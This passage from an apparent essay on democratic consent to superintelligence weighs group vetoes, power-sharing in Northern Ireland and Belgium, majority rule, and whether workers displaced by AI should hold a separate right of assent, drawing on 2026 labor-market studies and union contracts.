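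A defeat for the industry's opponents would be even weaker evidence of consent. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act dies in committee, companies may keep building without any vote on whether they should. Most bills fail, including popular ones, so this would hardly show that Americans had agreed to superintelligence. Nor would a majority necessarily have considered the question if the bill passed, since an intense minority might have frightened enough legislators into voting for it.

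A national vote on superintelligence alone, worded as plainly as the local measures, would be the closest thing to direct evidence. Congress would have to create one, because the United States has no national referendum. Advertising could still sway the result, but voters would at least know what they were deciding. If 60 percent voted to build, we would know which side the majority was on, but not how much the other 40 percent stood to lose, whether a discount or a livelihood.

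## Concurrent majorities and power-sharing between groups

A national vote on superintelligence would treat the public as one body, so 60 percent in favor would be enough to override the rest. Some theorists and governments instead divide the public into groups and let a measure pass only if each group agrees. In society A, if the 40 workers counted as a group, they could stop the project that the 60 customers want, and no one would have to measure how strongly the workers feel or how much they have at stake.

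### Calhoun's two majorities

John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former vice president, made the classic case for group vetoes in *A Disquisition on Government*, published posthumously in 1851. *Union and Liberty* (1992), an edition of his writings, includes the full text.

Calhoun assumes that people who hold power tend to use it for themselves. Elections let voters remove officials who do this, but they also give control to the majority, which faces the same temptation. A government can tax everyone at the same rate and still favor one group by spending the money on it. The country then divides into net payers and net recipients. Calhoun doubts that a written constitution can prevent this, because the majority controls the government that interprets the constitution.

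Calhoun's remedy depends on the distinction between a numerical and a concurrent majority. A numerical majority is more than half of the whole public. A concurrent majority exists when a majority within each major interest in society agrees. In society A, building superintelligence has a numerical majority of 60 to 40 but not a concurrent majority, because the workers refuse. In society B, where only the 40 patients want it, it has neither. Calhoun's rule can protect a group from a harmful law, but it can't get the patients something they badly need.

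Calhoun argues that giving each group a veto would not prevent all action, because when people must act and can act only together, "the necessity of the case will force to a compromise." He gives the example of a jury, whose twelve members usually agree because they have to. He also cites Poland, where for more than two centuries any member of the parliament could veto a law, thereby canceling everything else passed that session. Calhoun admits that foreign powers eventually exploited the need for unanimity to control the election of Poland's kings, and that the country lost its independence.

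Neither example supports Calhoun very well. Jurors have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict and are trying to answer a question of fact, while workers and customers want different things. Necessity forces a compromise only if everyone suffers without one. Suppose two groups are negotiating over a new law. If each would lose 10 units without a deal, both have a reason to give way. If one would lose 10 and the other nothing, the second can wait until it gets nearly everything it asks for. Calhoun assumed that a deadlock would stop the government and bring anarchy, which nobody wants. But a group that vetoes a new law usually just keeps the old one, which may suit it perfectly.

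### The people Calhoun left out

Liberty Fund's *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021) describes Calhoun as developing his theory of the concurrent majority mainly to defend slaveholders' interests. It asks why he thought slaveholders were a minority in need of protection but the people they enslaved were not. Calhoun's answer was that liberty is "a reward to be earned" and that some people are unfit for it.

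Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850. Calhoun's veto could stop legislators from passing a law or officials from enforcing one. If he had treated enslaved people as an interest, they could have vetoed the laws that kept them in slavery.

Calhoun's point that a lasting majority can exploit a lasting minority with different interests still stands, and the Liberty Fund essay finds his analysis useful for countries divided by religion or language. But his argument does not establish which groups should have a veto, and in South Carolina that choice mattered more than anything else in the theory. It also does not establish that vetoes produce compromise. Calhoun expected the threat of secession to persuade the North to give way, so that no state would have to secede, but South Carolina seceded ten years after his death.

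Calhoun's rule also doesn't protect minorities inside each group. Calhoun says people can trust the majority within their own group because its members all want the same things from government. But suppose 21 of the 40 workers in society A accept a deal that compensates only workers under 50. The other 19 lose their livelihoods and have no veto. If the reason for giving the 40 a veto also applies to the 19, it applies to any smaller group that the 19 might outvote, and eventually each person has a veto. If instead 21 workers oppose the project and 19 favor it, the 21 can block it even though the other 79 people in the society want it.

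Calhoun's partial reply is that giving vetoes to only "a few great and prominent interests" would remove most of the motive for exploitation, because so many people would have to agree that few would be left to exploit. This is a reasonable argument about the total amount of exploitation, but the 19 would still have little protection.

### Lijphart's four parts

The political scientist Arend Lijphart began with a puzzle about his native Netherlands. Dutch Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals had for decades lived largely separate lives, with their own schools, newspapers and unions, yet the country was stable. In a 1969 article, he argued that such countries could be stable if the leaders of each group cooperated, even when their followers had little to do with each other. He called this consociational democracy and developed the idea in a 1977 book, *Democracy in Plural Societies*.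 Wolff and Cordell, in *Power sharing*, list its four parts:

- *Grand coalition*: leaders of all the main groups govern together. Switzerland, for example, divides the seven seats in its national executive among its largest parties.
- *Mutual veto*: each group can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
- *Proportionality*: each group gets a share of parliamentary seats and public jobs that matches its size.
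- *Group autonomy*: each group runs its own affairs where it can, especially schools and culture.

The veto matters less here than in Calhoun's theory. If Catholics and Protestants each run their own schools, they never have to agree on what to teach, and a veto applies only to the decisions they still share. According to adambrown.info's *Lijphart democracy in plural societies*, a set of reading notes on the book, Lijphart expected leaders to make occasional concessions because they valued peace between the groups. He relied on leaders' good sense, whereas Calhoun thought the veto itself would make them sensible.

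Lijphart did not expect power-sharing to work everywhere. He thought it more likely to succeed in a small country with several groups, none of them a majority, whose leaders have a tradition of compromise. It also helps if people feel some loyalty to the country as a whole and face a common threat from outside, and if the boundaries between groups are clear.

Power-sharing has a mixed record. Wolff and Cordell list eight classic cases. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium had long periods of stable democracy, but Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not.

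### Whether power-sharing causes the peace

The philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1975 that even the countries where power-sharing seemed to succeed are doubtful evidence for it. Swiss voters settle many important questions by majority vote in referendums rather than leaving them to agreement between leaders. Austria's two main parties stopped governing together in 1966, and the country stayed peaceful. Perhaps these countries could share power because their divisions had never been very dangerous.

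Donald Horowitz, who studied ethnic conflict in Asia and Africa, made a similar objection in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). He thought Europe's religious and class divisions were milder than the conflicts to which people wanted to apply Europe's power-sharing model. He also doubted that leaders could safely compromise, since rivals within their own group would accuse them of betrayal. He preferred election rules that make politicians seek votes from other groups, so that moderation helps them win.

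Lijphart replied that a deeply divided country often has no chance of peaceful majority rule, and that without power-sharing it may have no democracy at all. Countries also usually adopt power-sharing when they are close to violence or already in it, so many would fail even if it helped. This biases the evidence in the opposite direction from the bias Barry identified, and eight cases are too few to separate these effects. Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, reviewed the debate and concluded that the theoretical arguments against Lijphart carried considerable weight.

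Group vetoes therefore have no proven record of producing agreement that could simply be carried over to superintelligence. How they work in practice depends heavily on their details, as examples from two countries show.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. It created an Assembly where unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members register as unionist, nationalist or other.

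Any 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly can sign a petition of concern to make a coming vote require cross-community support. According to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* (2026), the measure then needs either a majority of voting unionists and a majority of voting nationalists, or 60 percent of all members voting, including at least 40 percent of each group.

Suppose all 90 members vote, and 40 are unionists, 40 nationalists and 10 others. After a petition, 25 unionists can defeat a motion that the remaining 65 members support, because only 15 of the 40 unionists (37.5 percent) favor it. The 10 others have no such power, since neither test requires their agreement.

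Members who sign a petition of concern don't have to show that the measure would harm their community, and for years they used petitions freely. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counted the petitions in a single Assembly term. A Green Party member told The Detail of signing four, on ordinary policy issues such as welfare reform, and the chief whip of the Ulster Unionist Party complained that members had thrown petitions around "like confetti." In November 2015 the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), whose 38 seats were enough to file a petition alone, used one to defeat a motion for same-sex marriage that a narrow majority supported. Gay people are a minority among both unionists and nationalists and had no veto of their own, so a device for protecting minorities worked against them.

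Petitions then became rare. In its last report to the UK Parliament for that Assembly term, the UK government said there had been none since the Assembly was restored in January 2020. In a deal that month called *New Decade, New Approach*, the parties had promised to use petitions only as a last resort. But the Assembly had also shrunk from 108 seats to 90 in 2017, which left no party with the 30 members needed to file a petition alone. This may have restrained the parties more than their promise did.

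The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* added a waiting period, after which 30 members must confirm the petition. The 2020 deal also said that nobody should use petitions against motions with no legal effect. In December 2025, however, 31 unionists petitioned against a non-binding motion asking for observer status in the European Parliament. That day, members approved an amendment to the motion by 42 votes to 33; the amendment needed only a simple majority (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2025). The motion itself needed cross-community support and failed in January.

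The Ulster Unionist Party signed the petition and said it was protecting the "integrity of our constitutional arrangements." The Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, called the petition "a shameful perversion of democracy." Both may have been sincere, since a unionist can see closer ties with the EU as a step out of the United Kingdom, while anyone else can see them as a practical convenience.

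The Assembly had still not written the limit on non-binding motions into its own rules, and the SDLP, the main opposition party, complained about this after the vote. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Committee on Procedures Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) record that the committee was still working on a draft in May 2026 and agreed that petitioners could choose whether to give their reasons. So even under the reformed petition, other members may not know what vital interest is at stake.

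### Belgium's two alarm bells

Belgium has a Dutch-speaking majority and a large French-speaking minority. Under its constitution, three-quarters of either language group in a chamber of parliament can sign an "alarm bell" motion stating that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The chamber then stops work on the bill, and the cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers apart from the prime minister, has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion. The chamber then votes on that opinion or on an amended bill, as CPCP (2008), a Belgian civic education center, explains. If the cabinet can't agree, the government may fall and the country may face early elections.

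A language group can use the bell only once on the same bill, so it gets a delay and a negotiation, not a permanent veto. Using it also risks bringing down a government in which the group's own leaders serve, which gives members a good reason not to use it over something minor.

French-speaking parties used the alarm bell procedure on 29 April 2010, when Flemish parties wanted to split an electoral district around Brussels. The government had already resigned over the same dispute, according to *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010), so there was hardly a working cabinet to find a compromise. The parties eventually negotiated a compromise, and parliament split the district in 2012.

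Belgium has a second alarm bell, for ideological and philosophical minorities. It dates from 1971, when Christians feared discrimination from the secular majority among French speakers, and secular people feared it from the Christian majority among Dutch speakers. The speakers of the country's parliaments decide whether a complaint is admissible, and both chambers of the federal parliament then decide whether it is justified, so the minority does not judge its own claim.

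The Belgian Senate's *La procédure de la sonnette d'alarme idéologique et philosophique* (2023) found six uses of the alarm-bell procedure in 50 years. The speakers rejected four of the complaints as inadmissible. Of the other two, one led the Flemish parliament to amend its bill, and the federal chambers rejected the other in 2020 after a full examination. French-speaking members said little in that debate because they were reluctant to interfere in the other community's affairs.

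The Senate concluded that the procedure was outdated, partly because Belgium now had many small philosophies instead of two dominant ones. It proposed asking the Council of State, a body that advises on legislation, for an opinion within 30 days and leaving the final decision to the parliament where the dispute arose. In December 2025 the Belgian Council of Ministers approved draft bills to abolish the ideological bell.

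### Who decides what is vital

| | Who judges the claim | Effect | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition of concern | The members who sign it | Measure needs cross-community support | 115 in one five-year term |
| Language-group alarm bell | Three-quarters of the language group | Delay while the cabinet seeks agreement | Includes the 2010 electoral dispute |
| Ideological alarm bell | Parliamentary speakers, then both federal chambers | Bill waits for their verdict | Six in 50 years |

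A group that decides for itself which issues are vital can call any issue vital. If it loses nothing by using a veto, it has a reason to block every measure it mildly dislikes. It may even block measures it likes to win concessions, which Barry called an offensive veto. Suppose a project would benefit a group by 1 unit. The group can still threaten to veto it unless the others give it 3 more units, and if they refuse, a project that everyone wanted may fail. Something like this happened in Cyprus, where tax laws needed separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives. Turkish Cypriot representatives blocked a tax law in 1961 to press other demands, and the power-sharing government collapsed two years later.

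A group can do this less easily if outsiders judge the claim, but those outsiders may be the people it needs protection from. They may also be too polite or uninterested to examine the claim properly, as in Belgium.

An independent judge might do better. The Belfast human rights group CAJ argues in *Implementing the 'Petition of Concern'* (2018) that the 1998 agreement requires a special committee to examine each petitioned measure against human rights and equality standards, but that the Assembly never set up this process as required. CAJ (2023) later suggested letting Northern Ireland's Human Rights Commission rule on whether petitions are valid. That would probably have stopped the petition about observer status, since no human right was at stake. But a legal test would also exclude some losses that matter enormously to people, such as a clerk losing a job that a machine can now do, because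 no one has a human right to keep the same job in that situation.

The Assembly could also ration vetoes. If each group had two per term, it would have to save them for whatever it cared about most, like a committee member with storable votes. Nobody would have to judge how vital an interest was, although groups could still use their vetoes to extract concessions.

### Why majority rule can protect minorities

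The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in 2004 that vetoes mostly protect whoever benefits from existing arrangements, and that minorities are safer under majority rule. Suppose three equal groups, farmers, miners and teachers, divide 90 units of public money, and the farmers currently get all of it. If every group has a veto, the farmers can block any change forever. Under majority rule, the miners and teachers can outvote them and take 45 units each. The farmers can then offer the miners 60 units to change sides and keep 30 for themselves, and the teachers can make a counteroffer.

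No group in this example can be sure of staying in the majority. Each may need the others next year, so it has a reason to treat them decently. McGann proved more generally that as a rule requires more votes for change, the worst outcome that a voter could not overturn by finding allies either stays the same or gets worse.

McGann thought majority rule also helps with Dahl's problem of the intense minority. In a parliament that handles many issues, a small party can trade its votes on matters it hardly cares about for other parties' votes on the one it finds vital. He noted that the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark mostly pass laws by simple majority in parliaments elected by proportional representation, and that their politics are among the most consensual in the world. In the United States, by contrast, senators long obstructed civil rights laws with the filibuster, which in practice means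 that a bill needs more than a simple majority to pass.

His argument assumes that minorities can find allies. Unionists governed Northern Ireland without interruption from 1921 to 1972, and nationalists had almost nobody to bargain with. A minority in that position has a strong case for a veto, but one that can change allies needs it much less.

Opinion on AI cuts across parties, so opponents of AI are in the better position. A legislator who cares mainly about superintelligence could support a colleague's farm bill in exchange for the colleague's vote against building superintelligence. But the protection McGann describes comes largely from being able to overturn a bad decision later. Building superintelligence may be irreversible, so the losing side may need protection before the vote.

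Another of McGann's points applies well to AI. A veto on new laws preserves the wording of the old ones, but technology can change what that wording permits. A law that lets companies train any computer program they like was harmless when programs played chess. If a group could veto all changes to that law, it would stay the same even as newer programs changed the world completely.

### Narrower vetoes and taking turns

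The philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted to give vetoes to fewer groups and on fewer questions. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she proposed special representation for oppressed groups, including a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive rights policy for women and the use of reservation land for Native Americans. She excluded groups that share only an economic goal or a political opinion.

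Young's test would have denied slaveholders a veto and given one to the people they enslaved. It would also deny one to AI companies. But someone has to decide who is oppressed and which policies affect a group directly. Her two examples are fairly clear because the policies concern women's own bodies and Native Americans' own land. Superintelligence would affect nearly everyone directly, so her proposal gives much less guidance about who could veto it.

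The legal scholar Lani Guinier favored giving minorities a turn. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), she describes showing her young son a magazine puzzle about six children choosing a game. Four wanted to play tag and two wanted to play hide-and-seek. The expected answer was tag, but her son said the children would play both, one after the other.

For elections, Guinier recommended cumulative voting, in which each person has as many votes as there are seats and can give several to one candidate. Suppose 100 people elect a five-member AI commission, so each has five votes. If 20 opponents of superintelligence give all their votes to one candidate, that candidate gets 100. The other 80 people have 400 votes, enough to give five rival candidates only 80 each, so the opponents win a seat. With *n* seats, a group can guarantee itself one if it makes up more than 1 / (*n* + 1) of the voters,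 which is one-sixth when there are five seats.

Voters form their own groups at each election, so no official has to decide who belongs to the minority. This is an advantage for an issue like AI, on which people don't divide along familiar lines. But one seat out of five gives the opponents representation without a veto, and they would lose four to one if the other commissioners all disagreed with them.

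Taking turns on superintelligence itself could work only if the opponents went first, and some patients would then die before their own turn came.

### Which groups could have a veto over superintelligence

The groups in Northern Ireland and Belgium exist independently of any particular bill. People are usually born into them, their parties deal with each other on hundreds of issues, and their leaders can make promises and expect followers to keep them. A group that gives way on schools this year can ask for something on housing next year.

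Unlike groups that share power, people who fear superintelligence have no common leaders who could accept a compromise for them. They include Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who agree on little else. They could not trade concessions on housing, for example, because they disagree about it. Membership would also depend on opinion, so if anyone could join by saying they were afraid, people could create a veto simply by claiming one. The same is true of people who are enthusiastic about superintelligence.

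Political parties have the necessary leaders and organization, but neither party's voters are united for or against AI. A veto would mostly give party leaders one more thing to bargain with. AI companies are organized and have a clear common interest, but they are among the groups that least need help defending it. Patients with incurable diseases have an unusually strong interest in what superintelligence might do for them. However, they rarely have common representatives, and the group's membership changes as people fall ill, recover or die. Workers whose jobs AI would replace are a more plausible candidate, since unions already represent some of them.

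Countries fit Lijphart's description best. They last, they deal with one another on many subjects, and they have governments that can consent on their behalf. They already have something like a veto over treaties, because a country is generally not bound by a treaty it refuses to sign. A country can use that veto to stay out of a ban on superintelligence, but not to stop another country from building it. A government's consent can also hide the objections of a large minority at home, which brings back the problem of the 19 workers.

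Group autonomy removed many disputes from national politics in the Netherlands, but it is hardly an option for superintelligence. A religious community that refuses to use AI, like a town that bans data centers, would still have to live with superintelligence built elsewhere.

Calhoun's theory gives no group a veto if the main danger is that everyone will die. He wrote that if all parts of the community had the same interests, the right to vote would be protection enough, because nobody could harm others by law without harming themselves. People would still disagree about how likely the disaster was, but that disagreement is about facts, not about interests. His argument applies only where superintelligence would help some groups at the expense of others, for example by lowering prices and ending jobs.

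### What the veto blocks

If opponents and supporters of superintelligence somehow both qualified as groups, and each could veto any new law, the result would depend on the law already in force.

| Group with a veto over new laws | If the law bans superintelligence | If the law allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Can keep the ban | Cannot stop companies from building |
| Supporters | Cannot end the ban | Can prevent a ban |

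Calhoun feared government action, so he designed his veto to block it. But a private company would probably build superintelligence, and without a ban it would need no new law to do so. Opponents could therefore veto every bill in Congress without slowing the company, while supporters could block the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with a single veto. In the United States in 2026, giving both sides a veto would amount to choosing free development.

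Under the Statement's prohibition, by contrast, opponents would have the stronger position, and their veto would not help the patients in society B. So before discussing vetoes, the two sides would fight over which law should be in force when the vetoes began. They would have to settle that fight by other means, most likely an ordinary majority vote.

Neither starting point would create the necessity that Calhoun relied on, because each leaves one side content to wait. A default that both sides disliked would put more pressure on them to compromise. For example, Congress could halt all large AI training runs, including those for medical systems that many opponents of superintelligence want, until both groups agreed on permanent rules. This might work, but the delay would harm people waiting for the medical systems.

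A delay like Belgium's would be a more modest power. Opponents of superintelligence could force 30 days of negotiation before Congress lifted a prohibition, and supporters would lose little unless they were close to death. Supporters could force the same delay before Congress imposed a prohibition, which might give a company enough time to finish training the system Congress wanted to ban. To protect both sides equally, Congress would have to freeze the largest training runs during the delay.

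## Should displaced workers have to agree separately?

Separate assent is agreement that a particular group must give in addition to the agreement of the whole public. If displaced workers had this right, a national majority for superintelligence would not be enough unless they also agreed. Workers whose jobs AI threatens could hold such a veto more easily than people who simply fear or want superintelligence, because unions already represent some of them.

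The argument for giving it to them has five premises:

1. The losses fall on a group that we can identify.
2. The losses are severe.
3. Other people impose them for their own benefit.
4. The group is too small to protect itself in a general vote.
5. Money alone cannot repair the losses.

The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. For example, if the group were a majority, an ordinary vote would protect it, and if money could repair the losses, the public could compensate the group.

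### Who was losing work in late 2026

Far more workers feared losing a job to AI than said they had lost one. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The worry grew among workers with and without college degrees, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 percent said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of AI.

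The best recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. It found no widespread job loss, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent after November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

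This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed existing ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI explains all of it. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT. But the declines occurred mainly where people use AI to replace their own work rather than to assist it, as we would expect if AI were partly responsible.

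Other researchers have found less effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. Both results could be right, since graduates who can't get hired by software companies may be waiting tables and so not count as unemployed. In France, permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found no significant difference in total employment between companies that use AI heavily and other companies. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment in October.

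AI may change who gets jobs without reducing the number of jobs. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand*, used data from 41 countries to study foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI. Junior workers' share of the workforce fell, mainly because the affiliates added senior workers.

Call center work is a clearer case of an occupation in decline. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, after eight straight quarters of year-on-year decline. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that does not prove they caused it. In the Philippines, outsourcing companies employ about 1.9 million people and were still adding workers, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

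### Do the losers form a group?

Some displaced workers do have to agree separately. An employer that plans to replace workers at a call center or a port has a list of its employees there, so it knows whom to ask.

The young people in the payroll study are much harder to find. A graduate who applies for 50 programming jobs and hears nothing cannot tell whether a company gave the work to AI, hired someone better or never meant to fill the post. She would truthfully have answered "no" to Dixon's question, since she never had a job to lose. Even when people lose jobs they held, it is often unclear whether automation was responsible. Mills reports that the campaign adviser Andrew Mamo acknowledged this difficulty when discussing possible rules on AI layoffs.

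Current workers are the easiest group to identify, but the best evidence of harm concerns people without jobs. A union that could veto automation might accept a deal that protected every current member but closed the occupation to newcomers. The requirement for separate agreement would then be met without the consent of the newcomers, who are the people it should protect.

### How severe are the losses?

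Losing a long-held job can lower a worker's earnings for years. In their 1993 article "Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers," economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their employers shrank or closed. Several years later, they were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

Young people usually recover better from a bad start. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the gap closed within ten years. But employers resume hiring after a recession, and this finding offers little reassurance if they never do.

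Call-center workers fall in between. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, about 11 percent of those who moved to other work found better-paid jobs in areas such as technical support and software. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These losses are serious, but they vary too much to assume that a worker displaced by AI has been ruined.

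### Do other people impose the losses?

When a company replaces its payroll clerks with AI, its owners keep the savings or its customers pay less. The clerks may use AI too, but workers who already have good jobs seem to benefit most. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports a US survey in which people who use AI at work were more likely to hold high-quality jobs already.

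However, benefiting at someone else's expense is not always wrong. John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and that society gives the losers no right to be spared it. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery has no veto over it. By the same reasoning, a company that stops hiring graduates withholds a benefit from them, which needs less justification than imposing a loss.

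Mill's argument depends on the losers having other opportunities. The disappointed candidate can sit another examination, and the baker can work for her rival. If AI replaced only payroll clerks, most would eventually find other work. A clerk displaced by superintelligence might find that it had also taken every other job she could do. She could fairly object that she had agreed to compete with other people, but nobody had asked her about competing with superintelligence.

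### Is the group too small to win a vote?

The 45,000 longshoremen who struck at US ports in October 2024 were about one in 6,000 American adults, too few to win a national vote on port automation by themselves. But small groups with a lot at stake are often good at organizing, and the longshoremen got much of what they wanted by refusing to work. Scattered, unorganized workers such as payroll clerks most need the right to agree separately, but they would also have the most trouble using it.

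### What can money repair?

Severance pay replaces wages, but not colleagues, a reason to get up in the morning or skill at something people need. Still, workers have often accepted machines in exchange for money and security. In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast let employers mechanize in return for a fund of about $5 million a year. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed the wages of fully registered men, but casual workers did not get the same protection.

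That agreement suggests money can make up for much of the loss when it comes with enough security and the workers set the price. It can do less for someone who loves the work, and nothing for someone who dies in a disaster. But people who fear a disaster face the same danger as everyone else, so that danger gives displaced workers no special claim.

### If superintelligence displaces almost everyone

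AI in 2026 affected some occupations more than others, but superintelligence might displace surgeons and lawyers as well as clerks. If nearly everyone expected to lose their work, displaced workers would make up most of the electorate. They could protect themselves in an ordinary vote, so asking them separately would add almost nothing.

The difficult case is a gradual transition. Suppose AI takes the jobs of a different five people in a group of 100 each year. Each displaced person loses 30 units, and the other 95 gain 1 unit each from cheaper services. If people consider only the coming year, they approve by 95 to 5 every time. After 20 years, everyone has gained 1 unit 19 times and lost 30 units once, so everyone is 11 units worse off.

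Requiring the displaced workers to agree separately would stop this in the first year. The 95 gain only 95 units in total and would need 150 to compensate the five. If each displaced worker lost 10 units instead, the 95 could more than cover the 50 units needed, and the change could go ahead with everyone better off. The need for each year's losers to agree would therefore block the harmful transition but allow the beneficial one.

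This seems the best argument for separate assent, but voters could avoid this trap by deciding on the whole transition at once. If they knew everyone's turn would come, all 100 would have a reason to vote against the harmful version. A referendum on superintelligence should therefore describe where development is likely to lead, not just who would lose their jobs first.

Workers would also lose bargaining power as the transition went on. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Once superintelligence could do nearly all the work, companies could ignore a strike by nearly everyone. Workers who want guarantees would have to get them before that point.

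### Four working models of group assent

Indigenous peoples, German employees, Hollywood writers and American dockworkers all have some right to agree or refuse as a group.

| Model | Who consents | To what | Does refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, prior and informed consent | An indigenous people, through its own representatives | Relocation, and laws or projects that affect it | Yes for relocation; disputed for most projects |
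| German works councils | A council elected by employees | Technology that can monitor staff | Only until a conciliation committee decides |
| Hollywood writers' contracts | Union members, by voting on the contract | Rules for AI in scriptwriting | A writer can refuse to use AI; the union cannot stop studios from using it |
| US dockworkers' contract | Union members, by voting on the contract | Automation at East and Gulf Coast ports | Yes for full automation, until 2030 |

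*Free, prior and informed consent* appears in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Consent must be free of pressure, come before the decision, and rest on an understanding of what will happen. Under the declaration, a government may not move an indigenous people off its land without such consent. It must also consult them to obtain consent before approving a mine or dam there, but it is disputed whether it may go ahead if they refuse. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2007 that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

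The justification for requiring Indigenous peoples' consent does not transfer easily to workers. Indigenous peoples were often on the land before the state that now claims authority over it, and they govern themselves as peoples. A payroll clerk has no similar claim to payroll work. The case for seeking consent beforehand still applies, because workers have nothing to bargain with once a company has replaced them.

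In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a *works council*. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021, the council has been able to bring in an expert when it has to assess AI.

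These rights cover surveillance better than displacement. In 2024 a Hamburg labor court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without the works council's agreement, partly because the employer could not see the accounts' data. When a company with more than 20 employees plans mass layoffs, the council can negotiate over whether and how they happen but cannot forbid them. It can generally force the employer to accept a *social plan*, which compensates the people who lose their jobs. If the two sides disagree about the amount, the conciliation committee sets it.

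Hollywood's writers won their first AI rules with a strike. The studios initially refused to negotiate about AI, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for nearly five months. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the guild's eastern branch, lists the terms of the 2023 contract. AI does not count as a writer, a studio cannot force a writer to use it, and a studio must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to fix, it must treat the human as the first writer and cannot pay just the lower fee for a rewrite. A studio can still generate the screenplay, but it saves less money by doing so.

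The writers' next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. WGA (2026) reports that 4,282 members voted for it and 456 against. The contract keeps the 2023 terms and newly requires studios to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers, but WGA's summary mentions no right to refuse.

Actors won something closer to a veto in 2026. Producers who want an AI-generated performer must show that it adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If they cannot reach agreement with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports turnout of 19 percent, so fewer than 18 percent of eligible members voted yes. A minimum turnout seems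 sensible if a group's assent is meant to show that it accepts a loss.

Dockworkers went furthest in controlling the technology itself. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. A person familiar with the talks told Fortune that the eventual compromise ruled out full automation but gave ports more freedom to modernize if they hired new workers when they did so (*Dock workers reach agreement to end strike*, 2025). Nearly 99 percent of those voting approved the contract in February 2025, which runs until 30 September 2030, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025).

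Not all dockworkers saw this as a victory. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a harsh critic of the union's leaders, objected that semi-automated equipment could still spread under joint union-management committees. Even so, the contract shows that a group can refuse one kind of technology while setting conditions for another.

None of these groups can stop anyone from inventing a technology. Dockworkers in Savannah can keep a driverless crane out of their port, but an engineer in Rotterdam can still build one. A veto over superintelligence would be a much larger power, because a few thousand clerks could decide whether everyone else gets it.

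### Gains that could compensate and gains that do

A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few large changes pass this test. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker one. A change is a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement* if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do.

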